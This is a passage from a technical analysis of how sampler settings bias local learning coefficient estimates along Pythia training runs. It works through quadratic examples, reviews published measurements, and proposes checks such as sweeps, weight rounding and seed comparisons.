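Disagreement between chains shows that the estimate depends on the random seed. But chains can agree before they have settled, because they all start at the same point and can climb together. For a different sampler, Ji and colleagues require an effective sample size (the number of independent draws that would be equally informative) of at least 400. The Pythia runs at 1B and above have only 400 updates, including burn-in, and successive updates are strongly correlated. In Ji and colleagues' SGLD runs, both chains saw the batches in the same order,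 so comparing them can't show how much the estimate depends on the choice of text.

### Negative estimates

The true LLC is never negative, but the estimate is negative whenever the draws have a lower average loss than the checkpoint. This can happen when the checkpoint isn't at a minimum, as is generally the case in the middle of training.

Take a model with one parameter w and loss ½hw², whose minimum is at 0, and suppose the checkpoint is at w* = c. The draws follow a normal distribution with variance 1/P and mean γc/P, where P = nβh + γ. Their average loss is ½h(1/P + γ²c²/P²), and the checkpoint's loss is ½hc². The estimate is therefore

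λ̂ = ½ nβh/P − ½ nβh c² (1 − γ²/P²).

The first term is the estimate for a checkpoint at the minimum, and the second is the amount subtracted when the checkpoint starts above it. With h = 10, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 112.5c². The estimate turns negative once c exceeds 0.047, where the checkpoint's loss is only 0.011 nats above the minimum. At c = 0.1, the estimate is −0.875.

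If the pull is negligible, the penalty is nβ times the checkpoint's excess loss over the nearby minimum. An excess loss of 0.1 nats lowers the estimate by 3 at nβ = 30 and by 64 at nβ = 636. An estimate can therefore be much too low but still positive, and nothing in the output would show the error. The penalty can also vary during training, which could change the shape of an LLC curve even if λ stayed the same.

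Ji and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried the reference settings on Pythia-1B. They ran the estimator on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints, and between 21 and 24 of the 24 estimates were negative, depending on the settings. At a step size of 10⁻⁵, the median estimate was −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700. Dividing by nβ shows that the chains typically found parameters with a loss about 0.3 nats lower than the checkpoint's. Pythia learned from general text rather than strings of brackets, so the sampler's gradient steps were in effect fine-tuning it on the new task. At a step size of 10⁻⁴, the chains for the MLPs and the whole model diverged.

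Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull, but warn that the first two may explore too little and that a strong pull can outweigh the loss. A stronger pull can stop a chain from moving to a distant region with lower loss, but in the one-parameter example it can't make a negative estimate positive. As γ grows, both terms shrink towards zero, and the range of c that gives a positive estimate narrows.

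Another solution is to change the loss. For their main measurements, Ji and colleagues replace the error on the actual next token with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model's predictions move from the checkpoint's when its parameters change. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the checkpoint is always an exact minimum. The estimate then describes how tightly the checkpoint's predictions constrain the parameters, whether or not those predictions are correct.

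## How the sampler's settings change the estimate

The formula for one direction's contribution to the estimate extends to a whole network if the loss near the checkpoint is exactly quadratic. One can then rotate the coordinates so that the loss is a separate parabola along each axis, with curvatures μ₁ to μ_d. (The pull towards the checkpoint is equally strong in every direction, so the rotation doesn't affect it.) Adding up the contributions of all the axes gives

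λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ).

For a quadratic loss, the true λ is half the number of directions with nonzero curvature. The estimate is roughly half the number with curvature above γ/nβ, because directions with much more curvature than this count almost fully and those with much less count hardly at all.

With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the values that Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia, the cutoff is 10. If a network sampled without preconditioning has a thousand directions with curvature 1 and the rest are flat, each of the thousand contributes ½ × 30/330, so the estimate is about 45. If further training doubles their curvature, each contributes ½ × 60/360 and the estimate is about 83. The true λ is 500 in both cases because the number of curved directions hasn't changed. The estimate can therefore rise during training because curvature increases, even when the data constrain no additional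 directions.

New constraints could produce the same rise. If 833 more directions acquired curvature 1, the estimate would also go from 45 to 83. A higher inverse temperature separates the two cases:

| nβ (with γ = 300) | 1,000 directions, curvature 1 | 1,000 directions, curvature 2 | 1,833 directions, curvature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 45 | 83 | 83 |
| 300 | 250 | 333 | 458 |
| 3,000 | 455 | 476 | 833 |
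| 30,000 | 495 | 498 | 907 |
| True λ | 500 | 500 | 917 |

When every curvature is far below the cutoff, the formula reduces to ½(nβ/γ) Σμᵢ. The estimate is then proportional to the total curvature and is not a count. Ji and colleagues observed this in Pythia-1B. At one mild setting, their estimates for the model's 144 heads and MLPs had a rank correlation of 0.997 with total curvature, which takes much less compute to calculate.

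### Inverse temperature

In theory, the cutoff disappears as the dataset grows. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, quote Watanabe's theorem that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large n if β = β₀/log n, for any positive constant β₀. Then nβ grows without bound, γ/(nβ) goes to zero, and every curved direction is eventually counted. But the theorem gives no rule for choosing β₀ at a finite n, where the choice matters. It also assumes that the draws stay inside a bounded neighbourhood, which the soft pull doesn't guarantee.

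Urdshals and colleagues call β = 1/log n the only principled setting but found it too small for stable estimation. Their remark makes sense if n is the batch size of 32, which gives nβ = 9.2. They used nβ = 30, which the rule would give for about 150 data points. They cite a proof by Chen and Murfet (2025) that the temperature acts as a "resolution dial" on the loss landscape, so that the sampler in effect draws from a truncated posterior. They add that this effect isn't yet fully understood. The quadratic formula shows a simple version of the effect. Raising nβ from 30 to 300 at γ = 300 lowers the cutoff from 10 to 1, so directions with curvature between 1 and 10 start to count toward the estimate.

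The choice of temperature would matter little if the estimate levelled off over some range of temperatures. This would happen if the constrained directions were much steeper than all the others, leaving a gap in the spectrum of curvatures. The estimate in the worked example levels off at 500 for this reason.

Ji and colleagues looked for such a plateau in Pythia-1B without running a sampler. They approximated the distribution of each component's curvatures by repeatedly multiplying its curvature matrix by random vectors, then evaluated the quadratic formula at many settings. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, so the curvature matrix is the Fisher information, which describes how steeply the predictions change along each parameter direction. They measured displacements relative to the typical (root-mean-square) entry of each weight matrix.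 The table shows the median, over components, of the ratio between the estimate and the value it would have if it stayed proportional to total curvature.

| nβ/γ, in units of typical weight size | Step 8,000 | Step 143,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10² | 0.934 | 0.866 |
| 10³ | 0.744 | 0.584 |
| 10⁴ | 0.437 | 0.279 |
| 10⁵ | 0.206 | 0.108 |
| 10⁶ | 0.082 | 0.043 |

These numbers fall much more slowly than they would on a plateau, where they would drop tenfold from one row to the next. The estimate grows about fourfold for each of the last two tenfold increases in the table, then by factors of 6.7 and 8.4 up to 10⁸, as the many nearly flat directions come into range. The spectrum has no gap, so no temperature in this range gives a natural count of constrained directions. An estimate for such a network describes the directions above a particular cutoff, and anyone reporting it should also give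 the cutoff.

Sampling is also hard at high nβ. Ji and colleagues ran a gradient-based sampler with an accept-or-reject step on seven components at six checkpoints, with nβ from 100 to a million and three localisation strengths. Of the 630 combinations, 405 passed the convergence checks for both the real loss and its quadratic approximation. The failures were concentrated at nβ of 100,000 and above, where the steepest directions forced the sampler to take small steps and the other directions took very long to settle.

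### Localisation strength

In the quadratic formula, the estimate depends only on the ratio γ/nβ, so multiplying both γ and nβ by ten doesn't change it. In a real network, γ also determines how far the draws can move from the trained weights, and the quadratic approximation fails if they move too far.

To limit how far a model could move from its checkpoint, Ji and colleagues required the divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to stay below 0.02 nats, the loss to change by at most 0.1 nats, accuracy to change by at most 0.02, and no weight matrix to move by more than half its typical weight. When they added random noise to single components at 2.5% of typical weight size, all the perturbed settings met these limits for 99.96% of the component–checkpoint pairs. This fell to 88.5% of pairs at 10% noise and 17.9% at 40% noise.

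The SGLD chains moved much further, and none ended within the limits. Ji and colleagues tracked them for five components and the whole model at four checkpoints. With the settings from their own sweep, the median final distance from the checkpoint was 4.76 times the typical weight size. With the reference library's γ of 100, it was 2.96 or 6.88 times, depending on the step size, and was the same at both inverse temperatures they tried.

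The sampler's noise caused nearly all of the rise in loss. For the whole model at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 nats to an average of 10.56 during the chain. When Ji and colleagues removed the loss gradient and kept the same noise, it rose to 11.59. Both figures are close to the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing, so these draws contain little information about the shape of the loss near the checkpoint.

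Some LLC curves may therefore be just the loss curve turned upside down and rescaled. If the draws destroy the model's abilities, their loss is about the same whichever checkpoint they start from, so the estimate is roughly nβ times the difference between a constant and the checkpoint's loss. In Ji and colleagues' sweep, the whole-model estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the checkpoint's loss across the 154 checkpoints. Assuming the same loss for the draws at every checkpoint explained 92% of the variance in the harder of their two bracket tasks. From step 2,000 onward it explained only 49%, so the later estimates also reflected something else.

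A much stronger pull keeps the draws close. With γ = 10⁶ and a step size of 10⁻⁷, the chains moved by 0.08 times the typical weight size, all of them met the limits, and the whole model's loss was 1.41. But Ji and colleagues calculate that even holding the draws to 0.05 times the typical weight size takes a γ of about 700,000. With that γ and nβ = 636, the loss constrains the draws more than the pull does only in directions with curvature above about 1,100. In other directions, the pull alone limits the draws. The sampler is then returning its prior, and multiplying the loss increase by nβ just measures total curvature again.

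Ji and colleagues used the plain sampler, so their distances don't carry over directly to the preconditioned chains of Urdshals and colleagues, but the target distribution still gives some idea of what to expect. At γ = 300, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain has a standard deviation of 1/√300, or 0.058. The calculation by Ji and colleagues implies a typical weight of about 0.024 in Pythia-1B, so a settled chain would move such a weight by more than twice its usual size. Suppose that draws from a checkpoint with a loss of 2.5 nats did no better than uniform guessing, which has a loss of about 10.8 nats. The estimate would then be 30 × (10.8 − 2.5), or about 250, which is in the range reported for Pythia. Such an estimate would rise as the checkpoint's loss fell, so it's worth plotting any whole-model curve against the negative of the loss before reading more into it.

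Wide draws can also change the shape of a curve in less extreme cases. For the MLP in layer 2 (counting from zero), Ji and colleagues compared the sampled estimate with its quadratic approximation at nβ = 1,000. When they let the weights move by 40% of their typical size, the sampled estimate was higher by 2% at step 0, 44% at step 2,000 and 27% at step 32,000. With movement of 15%, the differences were 0.4%, 8% and 7%. With movement of 5%, the two estimates differed by no more than 1.2% for any component at any checkpoint. By allowing wide draws, a weak pull can therefore add to a rise around step 2,000, close to where induction heads form.

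### Step size and chain length

Stopping a chain early also limits the estimate, because the chain hasn't had time to spread out along directions with low curvature. Ji and colleagues derive the average over an unfinished chain on a quadratic loss, using exact gradients and including every update. For S updates of size η, a direction that is still far from settling contributes about nβμηS/4, which depends on neither γ nor the eventual equilibrium.

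For the same thousand directions of curvature 1, with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a settled chain with tiny steps gives an estimate of 45. With 200 updates, the average is 49 at a step size of 10⁻³, 39 at 10⁻⁴, 12 at 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 at 10⁻⁶. The estimate at 10⁻³ is slightly too high because large steps inflate the variance, and the others are too low because the chain hasn't finished spreading.

Comparing the formulas for unfinished and finished chains shows that a short chain acts like a pull of strength 2/(ηS). For Ji and colleagues' chains on single attention heads, this effective pull is 500. Their nominal γ was 0.012, so changing it tenfold in either direction would have made almost no difference. A sweep over γ with chains this short could make the estimate look robust only because γ has almost no effect.

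Larger steps have the opposite problem. When Ji and colleagues tried the reference library's settings on the whole model at nβ = 636, a step size of 10⁻⁵ gave a loss on closing brackets of 0.81 nats, below the checkpoint's 1.38. At 10⁻⁴, where the chain diverges, the loss was 3.42, so the sign of the estimate depends on the step size here.

With preconditioning, the step size for parameter i is ηGᵢ. In an unfinished chain, this changes how far each parameter spreads and so how much each direction contributes to the estimate. If gradients halve between two checkpoints, Gᵢ roughly doubles (unless the small constant δ dominates), so the sampler takes larger steps at the later checkpoint even though η is fixed. The contribution of a direction that hasn't settled also roughly doubles.

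Preconditioning can also hide part of a change in curvature. If random variation between batches dominates the gradient, and its variance rises in proportion to curvature, as it does for a model whose predicted probabilities are accurate, then doubling every curvature reduces Gᵢ by a factor of √2. The estimate from an unfinished chain would then rise by 41%, whereas it would double under plain SGLD. The worked example's values of 45 and 83 therefore aren't predictions for the published Pythia curves. Predicting those would require knowing Gᵢ at each checkpoint and how close the chains came to settling.

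### Batch size

The gradient of a small batch differs from the gradient over all the text, and this difference acts as extra noise. For the accurate model just described, the gradient on a single token has variance μ along a direction of curvature μ. If a batch has T tokens and they are independent, the plain sampler's draws have a variance larger by a factor of

1 + η(nβ)²μ / (4T).

With nβ = 3,000, a step size of 10⁻⁶ and μ = 100, the noise from a batch of 65,536 tokens, the size Urdshals and colleagues use, adds only 0.3% to the variance. A batch of 1,024 tokens would add 22%. These figures assume that tokens are independent, and the true effect is larger because neighbouring tokens in a text aren't. When nβ rises and the step size falls in proportion, the extra noise grows in proportion to nβ, so a batch size that works at nβ = 30 may be too small at 3,000.

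Errors in the baseline loss also matter more at high nβ. At nβ = 30,000, the estimate changes by 30 if the baseline text is 0.001 nats harder or easier to predict than the text used for the draws. Computing the checkpoint's loss on the same batches as the draws removes most of this error.

### Networks with a known coefficient

Deep linear networks are the best test of accuracy, because Aoyagi (2024) worked out their learning coefficients exactly. Many settings of their matrices give the same product. For example, a network with two layers of width 100 has 20,000 parameters, but their product is a matrix with only 10,000 entries. If that matrix is invertible, the data constrain 10,000 directions in parameter space and λ is 5,000. If it has lower rank, the parameters have more freedom to vary and λ is lower.

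Hitchcock and Hoogland turned Lau and colleagues' test on these networks into a benchmark for samplers. Unlike the earlier test, their method can generate solutions with different known LLCs within the same network. This matters because a researcher who compares checkpoints from a training run is also comparing different solutions in one network. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks of up to about 100 million parameters. SGLD with the RMSProp preconditioner, the type of sampler that Urdshals and colleagues use for Pythia, captured the local geometry best.

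Existing theory can't explain why the samplers do so well. The loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N in the parameters, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD assume the gradient doesn't grow this fast, and that an older theorem shows that the Langevin sampler with a fixed step size and exact gradients diverges when it does. Those results concern sampling from the entire distribution, whereas the benchmark starts its chains at a minimum and tests sampling only in the region around it.

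These tests differ greatly from the Pythia runs in their sampler settings as well as their architecture. Lau and colleagues' settings for deep linear networks of about 100 million parameters give a cutoff of 0.000014, compared with 10 for Pythia. The two cutoffs aren't strictly comparable, because the losses and the scales of the weights differ. Still, a sampler that works perfectly at both settings could detect nearly every curved direction at the first and miss most of them at the second.

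The size of the Pythia estimates is consistent with this. They are in the hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic and list among the serious problems with current practice. If every parameter were pinned down, λ would range from 7 million for the smallest model to about 3.4 billion for the largest. The true values could be far lower because networks have a lot of redundancy, but the estimates are weak evidence that they are. On a quadratic loss, an estimate of 300 at these settings could come from just over 600 very steep directions, or from 400 million directions with a curvature of 0.000015 each. The true λ would be about 300 in the first case and 200 million in the second.

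### Comparing checkpoints at fixed settings

Urdshals and colleagues hypothesize that the effect of temperature doesn't confound comparisons between different points in training, and they use this to defend comparing a model's checkpoints at fixed sampler settings.

Using the same settings at every checkpoint prevents changes in nβ from moving the curve. But in the worked example, the estimate rose from 45 to 83 even though the settings were fixed and λ stayed at 500. The hypothesis holds only if the curvatures around and below the cutoff stay on roughly the same scale throughout training.

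In Pythia-1B, on Ji and colleagues' bracket task, the total curvature of a component fell during training by a median factor of 9.4, then rose again late in the run. Between steps 8,000 and 143,000, it roughly doubled for several components. If one of these also followed the median figures in the spectrum table, its estimate would rise by 85% at an nβ/γ of 100, by 28% at 10,000 and by 5% at a million. Each of the three curves would come from fixed settings, but a reader could take the first to show a major change, the second a moderate one and the third almost none.

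The typical weight of 0.024 gives a rough conversion of the published Pythia settings to this scale. An nβ/γ of 0.1 becomes about 175, close to the end where the estimate mostly measures total curvature. The conversion is crude because the spectra come from single components and brackets, while the Pythia curves come from whole models and ordinary text. Draws this wide also leave the region where the quadratic formula is accurate.

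Using "the same settings" at every checkpoint can also mean allowing either the same absolute change to the weights or the same change relative to their size. A fixed γ does the first. Because the weights grow during training, the same absolute change is large relative to the early weights and small relative to the late ones. Ji and colleagues measured seven components both ways, and for the MLP in layer 2 the two methods gave opposite trends. Half the total curvature fell from 2.80 at step 0 to 0.51 at the end when they used the same absolute scale, but rose from 0.13 to 0.51 when they scaled displacements to the weights at each checkpoint. The usual estimator corresponds to using an absolute scale, but the theory does not establish that this is the right choice at finite temperature.

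Urdshals and colleagues also found that the estimates track how coarsely one can round the weights, but rounding raises the loss more when the curvature is steeper, so this agreement can't separate steepness from new constraints either. A curve estimated at fixed settings can support a weaker claim, that small changes to the weights came to raise the loss more or less between two checkpoints. Showing that the data came to constrain more directions requires estimates at several settings.

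### A sweep for one claim

Suppose that the estimate for Pythia-410M rises sharply somewhere in training. Testing this doesn't require repeating the entire curve. Three checkpoints will do, one before the rise, one during it and one after, each with these six runs:

| Run | nβ | γ | Step size | Updates | Batch size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 30 | 300 | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 32 |
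| Closer | 300 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 32 |
| Closest | 3,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 200 | 32 |
| Longer | 3,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 800 | 32 |
| Larger batch | 3,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 200 | 128 |
| Lower cutoff | 30,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 2,000 | 32 |

The first three runs share a cutoff of 10, so they should agree on a quadratic loss. They differ in how far the draws move from the checkpoint, from about 2.4 times the typical weight size to about 0.24 times (if Pythia-410M's weights are similar in size to those of the 1B model). Ji and colleagues show that strengthening the pull toward the checkpoint while keeping nβ/γ fixed proportionally reduces the leading error from non-quadratic terms, so each step from one run to the next cuts that error by a factor of ten. If the rise appears in the published run but not in the run that stays closest to the checkpoint, draws far from the checkpoint caused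 it.

These closer runs need no extra updates, because when nβ and γ are multiplied by ten and the step size is divided by ten, each update shrinks the displacement by the same fraction as before. With preconditioning, this assumes that the code computes Gᵢ from the loss gradient before multiplying that gradient by nβ. If the code multiplies first, Gᵢ already falls as nβ rises, so the step size should stay the same.

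The longer run and the run with larger batches test the sampler. If either changes the estimated rise by more than the chains differ from each other, the other results can't be interpreted yet. Fixing the sampling problem first is better than averaging over the runs.

The last run lowers the cutoff from 10 to 1 to distinguish steeper curvature from new constraints. In the worked example, this reduces the 83% rise to 33% if the existing directions became steeper, and leaves it at 83% if new directions appeared. Pythia-1B's spectrum has no gap, so a real result will probably fall in between, and the researcher can then only say that both happened. If the estimate rises in all six runs but rises less at the lower cutoff, the result still supports the claim that changes to the weights came to raise the loss more.

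The higher values of nβ also magnify the bias at checkpoints that aren't at a minimum, so for the whole sweep it is safer to use the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss than the next-token error. Every 200 updates take about 25 minutes at a batch size of 32, so the six runs take just under 9 GPU-hours per checkpoint, or about 26 for all three checkpoints.

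## Whole-model estimates along the Pythia training runs

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of nine whole Pythia models, from 14M to 6.9B parameters, at checkpoints between step 2,000 and step 90,000. In the six models from 160M up, the estimate rises smoothly with training, without the falls that Hoogland and colleagues found in small transformers. The curves for 14M, 31M and 70M are less regular.

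This range covers 4.2 to 189 billion tokens. Urdshals and colleagues left out later checkpoints because of "apparent instability in the original training runs", so the smooth rise is known only for the first 63% of training. Instability may not justify the same cutoff for every model size. Pythia-1B had a loss spike late in training and the smallest models lose accuracy, but the 410M model doesn't. Wang and colleagues list public loss logs up to step 143,000 for the 70M, 160M and 410M models. A researcher could use these to check which runs were unstable after step 90,000 and extend the curves for the stable ones.

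### The three irregular curves

The strangest point is Pythia-14M at step 90,000, where the estimate is very large. Urdshals and colleagues suspect unstable training and leave this checkpoint out of most of their comparisons. Wang and colleagues found no public loss log for 14M or 31M, but computing the loss at steps 89,000, 90,000 and 91,000 would reveal any spike. The rounding algorithm used by Urdshals and colleagues, which doesn't use the sampler, also failed at this checkpoint and on Pythia-70M at step 90,000. The 14M failure is some independent evidence that the checkpoint's weights are unusual.

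The sampler could also be causing the irregular curves. At nβ = 30, an estimate far above 250 would mean that the sampled weights predict worse than uniform guessing, which happens when a chain diverges. The three irregular models are the only ones for which Urdshals and colleagues used a step size above 10⁻⁴. Rerunning them at 10⁻⁴ would test whether the larger step size is responsible, with 2,000 updates for 14M and 600 for the other two to give the chains as much time to spread out as before. The loss of accuracy in small models is a less convincing explanation, since 160M also loses accuracy but has a smooth curve.

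Anyone repeating these runs may get different weights. The Pythia-14M address still held the deduplicated model when the first version of the paper came out, so the outlier may belong to a model that has since moved. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) also encountered the faulty 2.8B files, which load identical weights at steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000. A rising 2.8B curve can't come from those files, so it may come from the deduplicated model.

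### Rounding the weights as a check

Urdshals and colleagues checked their estimates against something that doesn't require a sampler, namely how coarsely one can round a model's weights before its predictions get much worse. The volume law suggests a connection. Rounding to a grid with spacing h moves the weights somewhere within a cell of volume about h^d, where d is the number of parameters. If every point in that cell is to have an excess loss below ε, the cell has to fit inside the low-loss region, so h^d can't exceed V(ε). Setting the two equal, and dropping the constant and the logarithmic factor from the volume law, gives

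bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

A higher λ therefore calls for a finer grid and more bits.

To measure this on a checkpoint, they proceeded as follows:

1. Choose an even number of levels n_q and a range from −m to m.
2. Move any weight outside the range to its nearest end, then round every weight to the nearest of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values. With n_q = 16, these are 15 values spaced m/7 apart.
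3. Search for the m that gives the rounded model the lowest loss.
4. Find the smallest n_q for which rounding raises the loss by at most 0.5 nats. This is the critical n_q.

They chose a tolerance of 0.5 because the loss starts to climb steeply around there as the grid gets coarser. A loss increase of 0.5 is large, since it means the probability of the correct token falls by 39% on geometric average. Other tolerances gave curves of similar shape.

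The critical n_q rises with the LLC estimate. Straight-line fits have an R² of 0.98 or more, but Urdshals and colleagues fitted each line only to a selected range of checkpoints. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range, so the choice of range accounts for some of the high R².

They also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights, with weaker results:

| Change to the model | What they measured | Relation to the LLC estimate |
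| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding, with m chosen to minimise the loss | Critical n_q | Rises, with R² of at least 0.98 over selected checkpoints |
| Rounding, with m set to the largest weight | Critical n_q | Rises, but straight lines fit less well |
| Factorising weight matrices | Smallest share of parameters that keeps the loss within 0.5 nats | Mostly rises, but levels off late in the 6.9B run |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Largest noise that keeps the loss within 0.5 nats | Mostly falls |
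| Adding equally strong noise to every weight | Largest noise that keeps the loss within 0.5 nats | More complicated |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Loss after retraining | Too jagged for a comparison |

For factorisation, Urdshals and colleagues split each chosen matrix into factors and dropped its smallest singular values, removing the directions in which the matrix has the least effect. They did not factorise the first and last layers or the embedding matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and back. The embeddings hold most of the parameters in the small models, so the share of parameters kept stays close to 1 however much the other matrices are compressed. Late in the 6.9B model's training, the loss curve becomes steep once the loss has increased by 1 to 1.5 nats. The 0.5 threshold may therefore be wrong for those checkpoints, which could explain the levelling off.

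For pruning, they removed heads at random and retrained for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. The result depends on which heads were removed and how well the rest can compensate, so the jagged curves aren't surprising.

The noise results are more of a problem for the estimator. It pulls equally on every weight, so noise of the same strength on every weight is the closest match to what it does. On a quadratic loss, noise of standard deviation σ raises the loss by ½σ² times the total curvature. If the estimate were proportional to total curvature, the largest tolerable σ would be inversely proportional to the square root of the estimate. Urdshals and colleagues didn't find such a simple relation, and they think changes in the size of the weights during training are probably involved.

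Growing weights could also contribute to the stronger results. If every weight doubles but the model tolerates the same absolute errors, rounding requires about twice as many levels to cover the wider range at the same spacing, and the largest tolerable proportional noise halves. Both changes are in the direction that Urdshals and colleagues report and can occur without a change in λ.

### The formula predicts far smaller changes

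The rounding results don't confirm the formula that motivated them. In the formula, the logarithm of n_q is proportional to λ, whereas the straight lines fit n_q itself. This difference matters little over a narrow range, but the sizes of the changes disagree more with the formula.

At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per parameter, or λ bits for the whole network. If the estimate for Pythia-410M rises by 100, the network should need 100 more bits. The smallest possible increase in the critical n_q is 2, because n_q must be even. Going from 16 to 18 levels adds 0.17 bits per parameter, or about 70 million bits for the network. Any visible rise in n_q is therefore hundreds of thousands of times larger than the formula predicts from the estimates.

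The true λ could be much larger than the estimates, but it can't exceed d/2. Raising λ from 0 to d/2 would add half a bit per parameter and increase n_q by a factor of 1.41. The constant that the formula leaves out can have just as large an effect. For example, doubling every curvature shrinks the low-loss volume, which adds half a bit per parameter without changing λ.

If the loss is quadratic, rounding with spacing Δ produces errors with variance Δ²/12, which raise the loss by Δ²/24 times the total curvature. If the total curvature quadruples, the spacing has to halve to keep the loss increase the same, so the model needs about twice as many levels. Curvature alone can therefore make n_q rise along with the LLC estimate.

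### Two quantities that both rise with training

Even without these problems, a high correlation along a single training run would be weak evidence. The estimate and the critical n_q both rise with training, and almost any two smoothly rising quantities correlate strongly. For example, at six checkpoints whose step numbers double from 2,000 to 64,000, the logarithm of the step number and its fifth root correlate with an R² of 0.99, though neither contains any information about the model.

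Urdshals and colleagues also plot the critical n_q against training step, and the curves look much like those against the LLC. It would be useful to fit n_q to the logarithm of the step and to the checkpoint's loss, and see whether the LLC estimate predicts n_q any better than either. If it doesn't, one could use the loss instead and save the GPU time spent estimating the LLC.

The learning rate is another possible common cause. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training dynamics impact post-training*, studied rounding errors along open training runs of up to 32B parameters and 15 trillion tokens. They found that the errors depend on a complex interaction between the learning rate and other training settings, and that the loss and the rounding error diverge once the learning rate decays. Pythia's learning rate decays from step 1,430 onward, so every checkpoint that Urdshals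 and colleagues used comes from the decay period. The schedule could be raising the critical n_q, and it might also affect the LLC estimate.

Comparing runs at the same step would remove the shared trend. One could estimate the LLC and the critical n_q of all ten Pythia-410M seeds at, say, step 50,000; the LLC estimates would take about four GPU-hours. If the runs with higher LLC estimates also need more levels, the LLC estimate contains information that the step number doesn't. This only works if the runs differ by more than the sampler's error, so each estimate would need repeating with new sampler seeds. The two runs with loss spikes should be analysed separately, since two outliers among ten points could create a correlation by themselves.

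### Induction heads form before the curves begin

The smooth curves don't rule out that large models develop in stages, because the best-known candidate for a stage, the formation of induction heads, happens before step 2,000 in Pythia. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each and tracked the average score of the top 2% of heads. In all seven, induction heads emerge at around step 1,000. Their scores rise sharply and then level off or decline slightly, and the models start to get better at learning from examples in the prompt at about the same time.

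Eight checkpoints are too few to date this precisely, but the result agrees with the earlier figure of about step 1,190. The LLC curves start about 1,000 steps after the induction heads appear, when most of the sharp rise is probably over.

The same paper also tracked function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. These heads appear at around step 16,000, well inside the range of the LLC curves, but their scores grow gradually until the end of training. One would expect gradual growth to produce a smooth LLC curve, so a smooth curve isn't evidence against a connection between these heads and the LLC.

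A whole-model estimate might also miss a new mechanism. If a circuit forms and lowers the loss by 1 nat on 2% of tokens, the average loss falls by 0.02 nats. If the sampler's draws destroy the new ability along with everything else, the estimate rises by 30 × 0.02 = 0.6, which is too small to notice on a curve with values in the hundreds. With draws that wide, the curve could be smooth just because the loss is smooth, though Ji and colleagues found that the estimate matched the loss less closely after step 2,000.

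Restricting the measurement to suitable tokens can make a transition easier to detect. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) looked for induction in the public Pythia checkpoints and found only a suggestive signal, so it trained a new Pythia-14M with much more frequent checkpoints. It then measured how strongly the losses on different tokens rise and fall together across parameter settings sampled near a checkpoint. Each test sequence consisted of random tokens followed by the same tokens again, and no two sequences shared a token. The repeated tokens in different sequences therefore had nothing in common except that a model could predict them by copying. The correlation between them increased as the induction heads formed, just after the heads' induction scores began to rise. This shows that sampling near a checkpoint can detect the transition in a Pythia-sized model,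 at least with frequent checkpoints and text chosen for the purpose, but the LLC of the whole model might not show it.

Other measurements on the larger Pythia models do show phases. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how evenly the internal vectors of OLMo 2 and of Pythia models with 1B or more parameters spread over the available directions. It reports three phases during pretraining, with the same pattern at different layer depths. These phases are compatible with a smooth LLC curve, because the spread of the vectors and the loss's sensitivity to the parameters are different properties. A smooth LLC curve is therefore not enough to infer that a model develops smoothly in general.

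The curves are evidence against a large jump or a lasting fall in the whole-model estimate between steps 2,000 and 90,000, at least with these sampler settings and in models from 160M parameters up. A brief fall could still have occurred between two checkpoints.

Testing the early period would take little compute. Dahiya and Blondin published 59 checkpoints between steps 100 and 3,000 of their retrained Pythia-160M. At about ten minutes per estimate, the whole curve would take roughly ten GPU-hours. If the curve also rises smoothly while induction heads form, that would be much better evidence against visible stages than the curves that start at step 2,000. If it bends, the end of the warm-up could be the cause.

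### No LLC curve for OLMo

There doesn't appear to be a published LLC curve for OLMo, OLMo 2 or Olmo 3. Ji and colleagues mention earlier work that applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models up to 6.9B and to a 9B reward model (a model that scores other models' answers), but none that applied them to OLMo. Their own Pythia-1B sweep on brackets seems to be the only other whole-model curve along a released run of this kind. The evidence for the smooth rise therefore comes from one model family, one training dataset and one set of authors.

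*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes phases of expansion and compression along the OLMo 2 training runs, and finds a broadly similar path in the 1.7B model of another open family, SmolLM2. "Compression" there refers to the model's internal representations of text, not to how coarsely its weights can be rounded, so such a phase is no reason to expect the LLC to fall.

The early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B would be the most convenient place to start. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 of them, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. It studied them with probes, which are simple classifiers that test what information a model's internal vectors contain. Estimating the LLC at all 37 would take about a day on one H200, judging by the time that Pythia-6.9B took. The step size would have to be chosen again, because Pythia's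 settings may not suit a different architecture.

Such a curve would include the period that Urdshals and colleagues left out, but its checkpoints are no more closely spaced than Pythia's. Only the checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000 and 2,000 cover the first 4.2 billion tokens. If OLMo forms induction heads after about as much text as Pythia does, a rise between steps 1,000 and 2,000 would consist of just two points.

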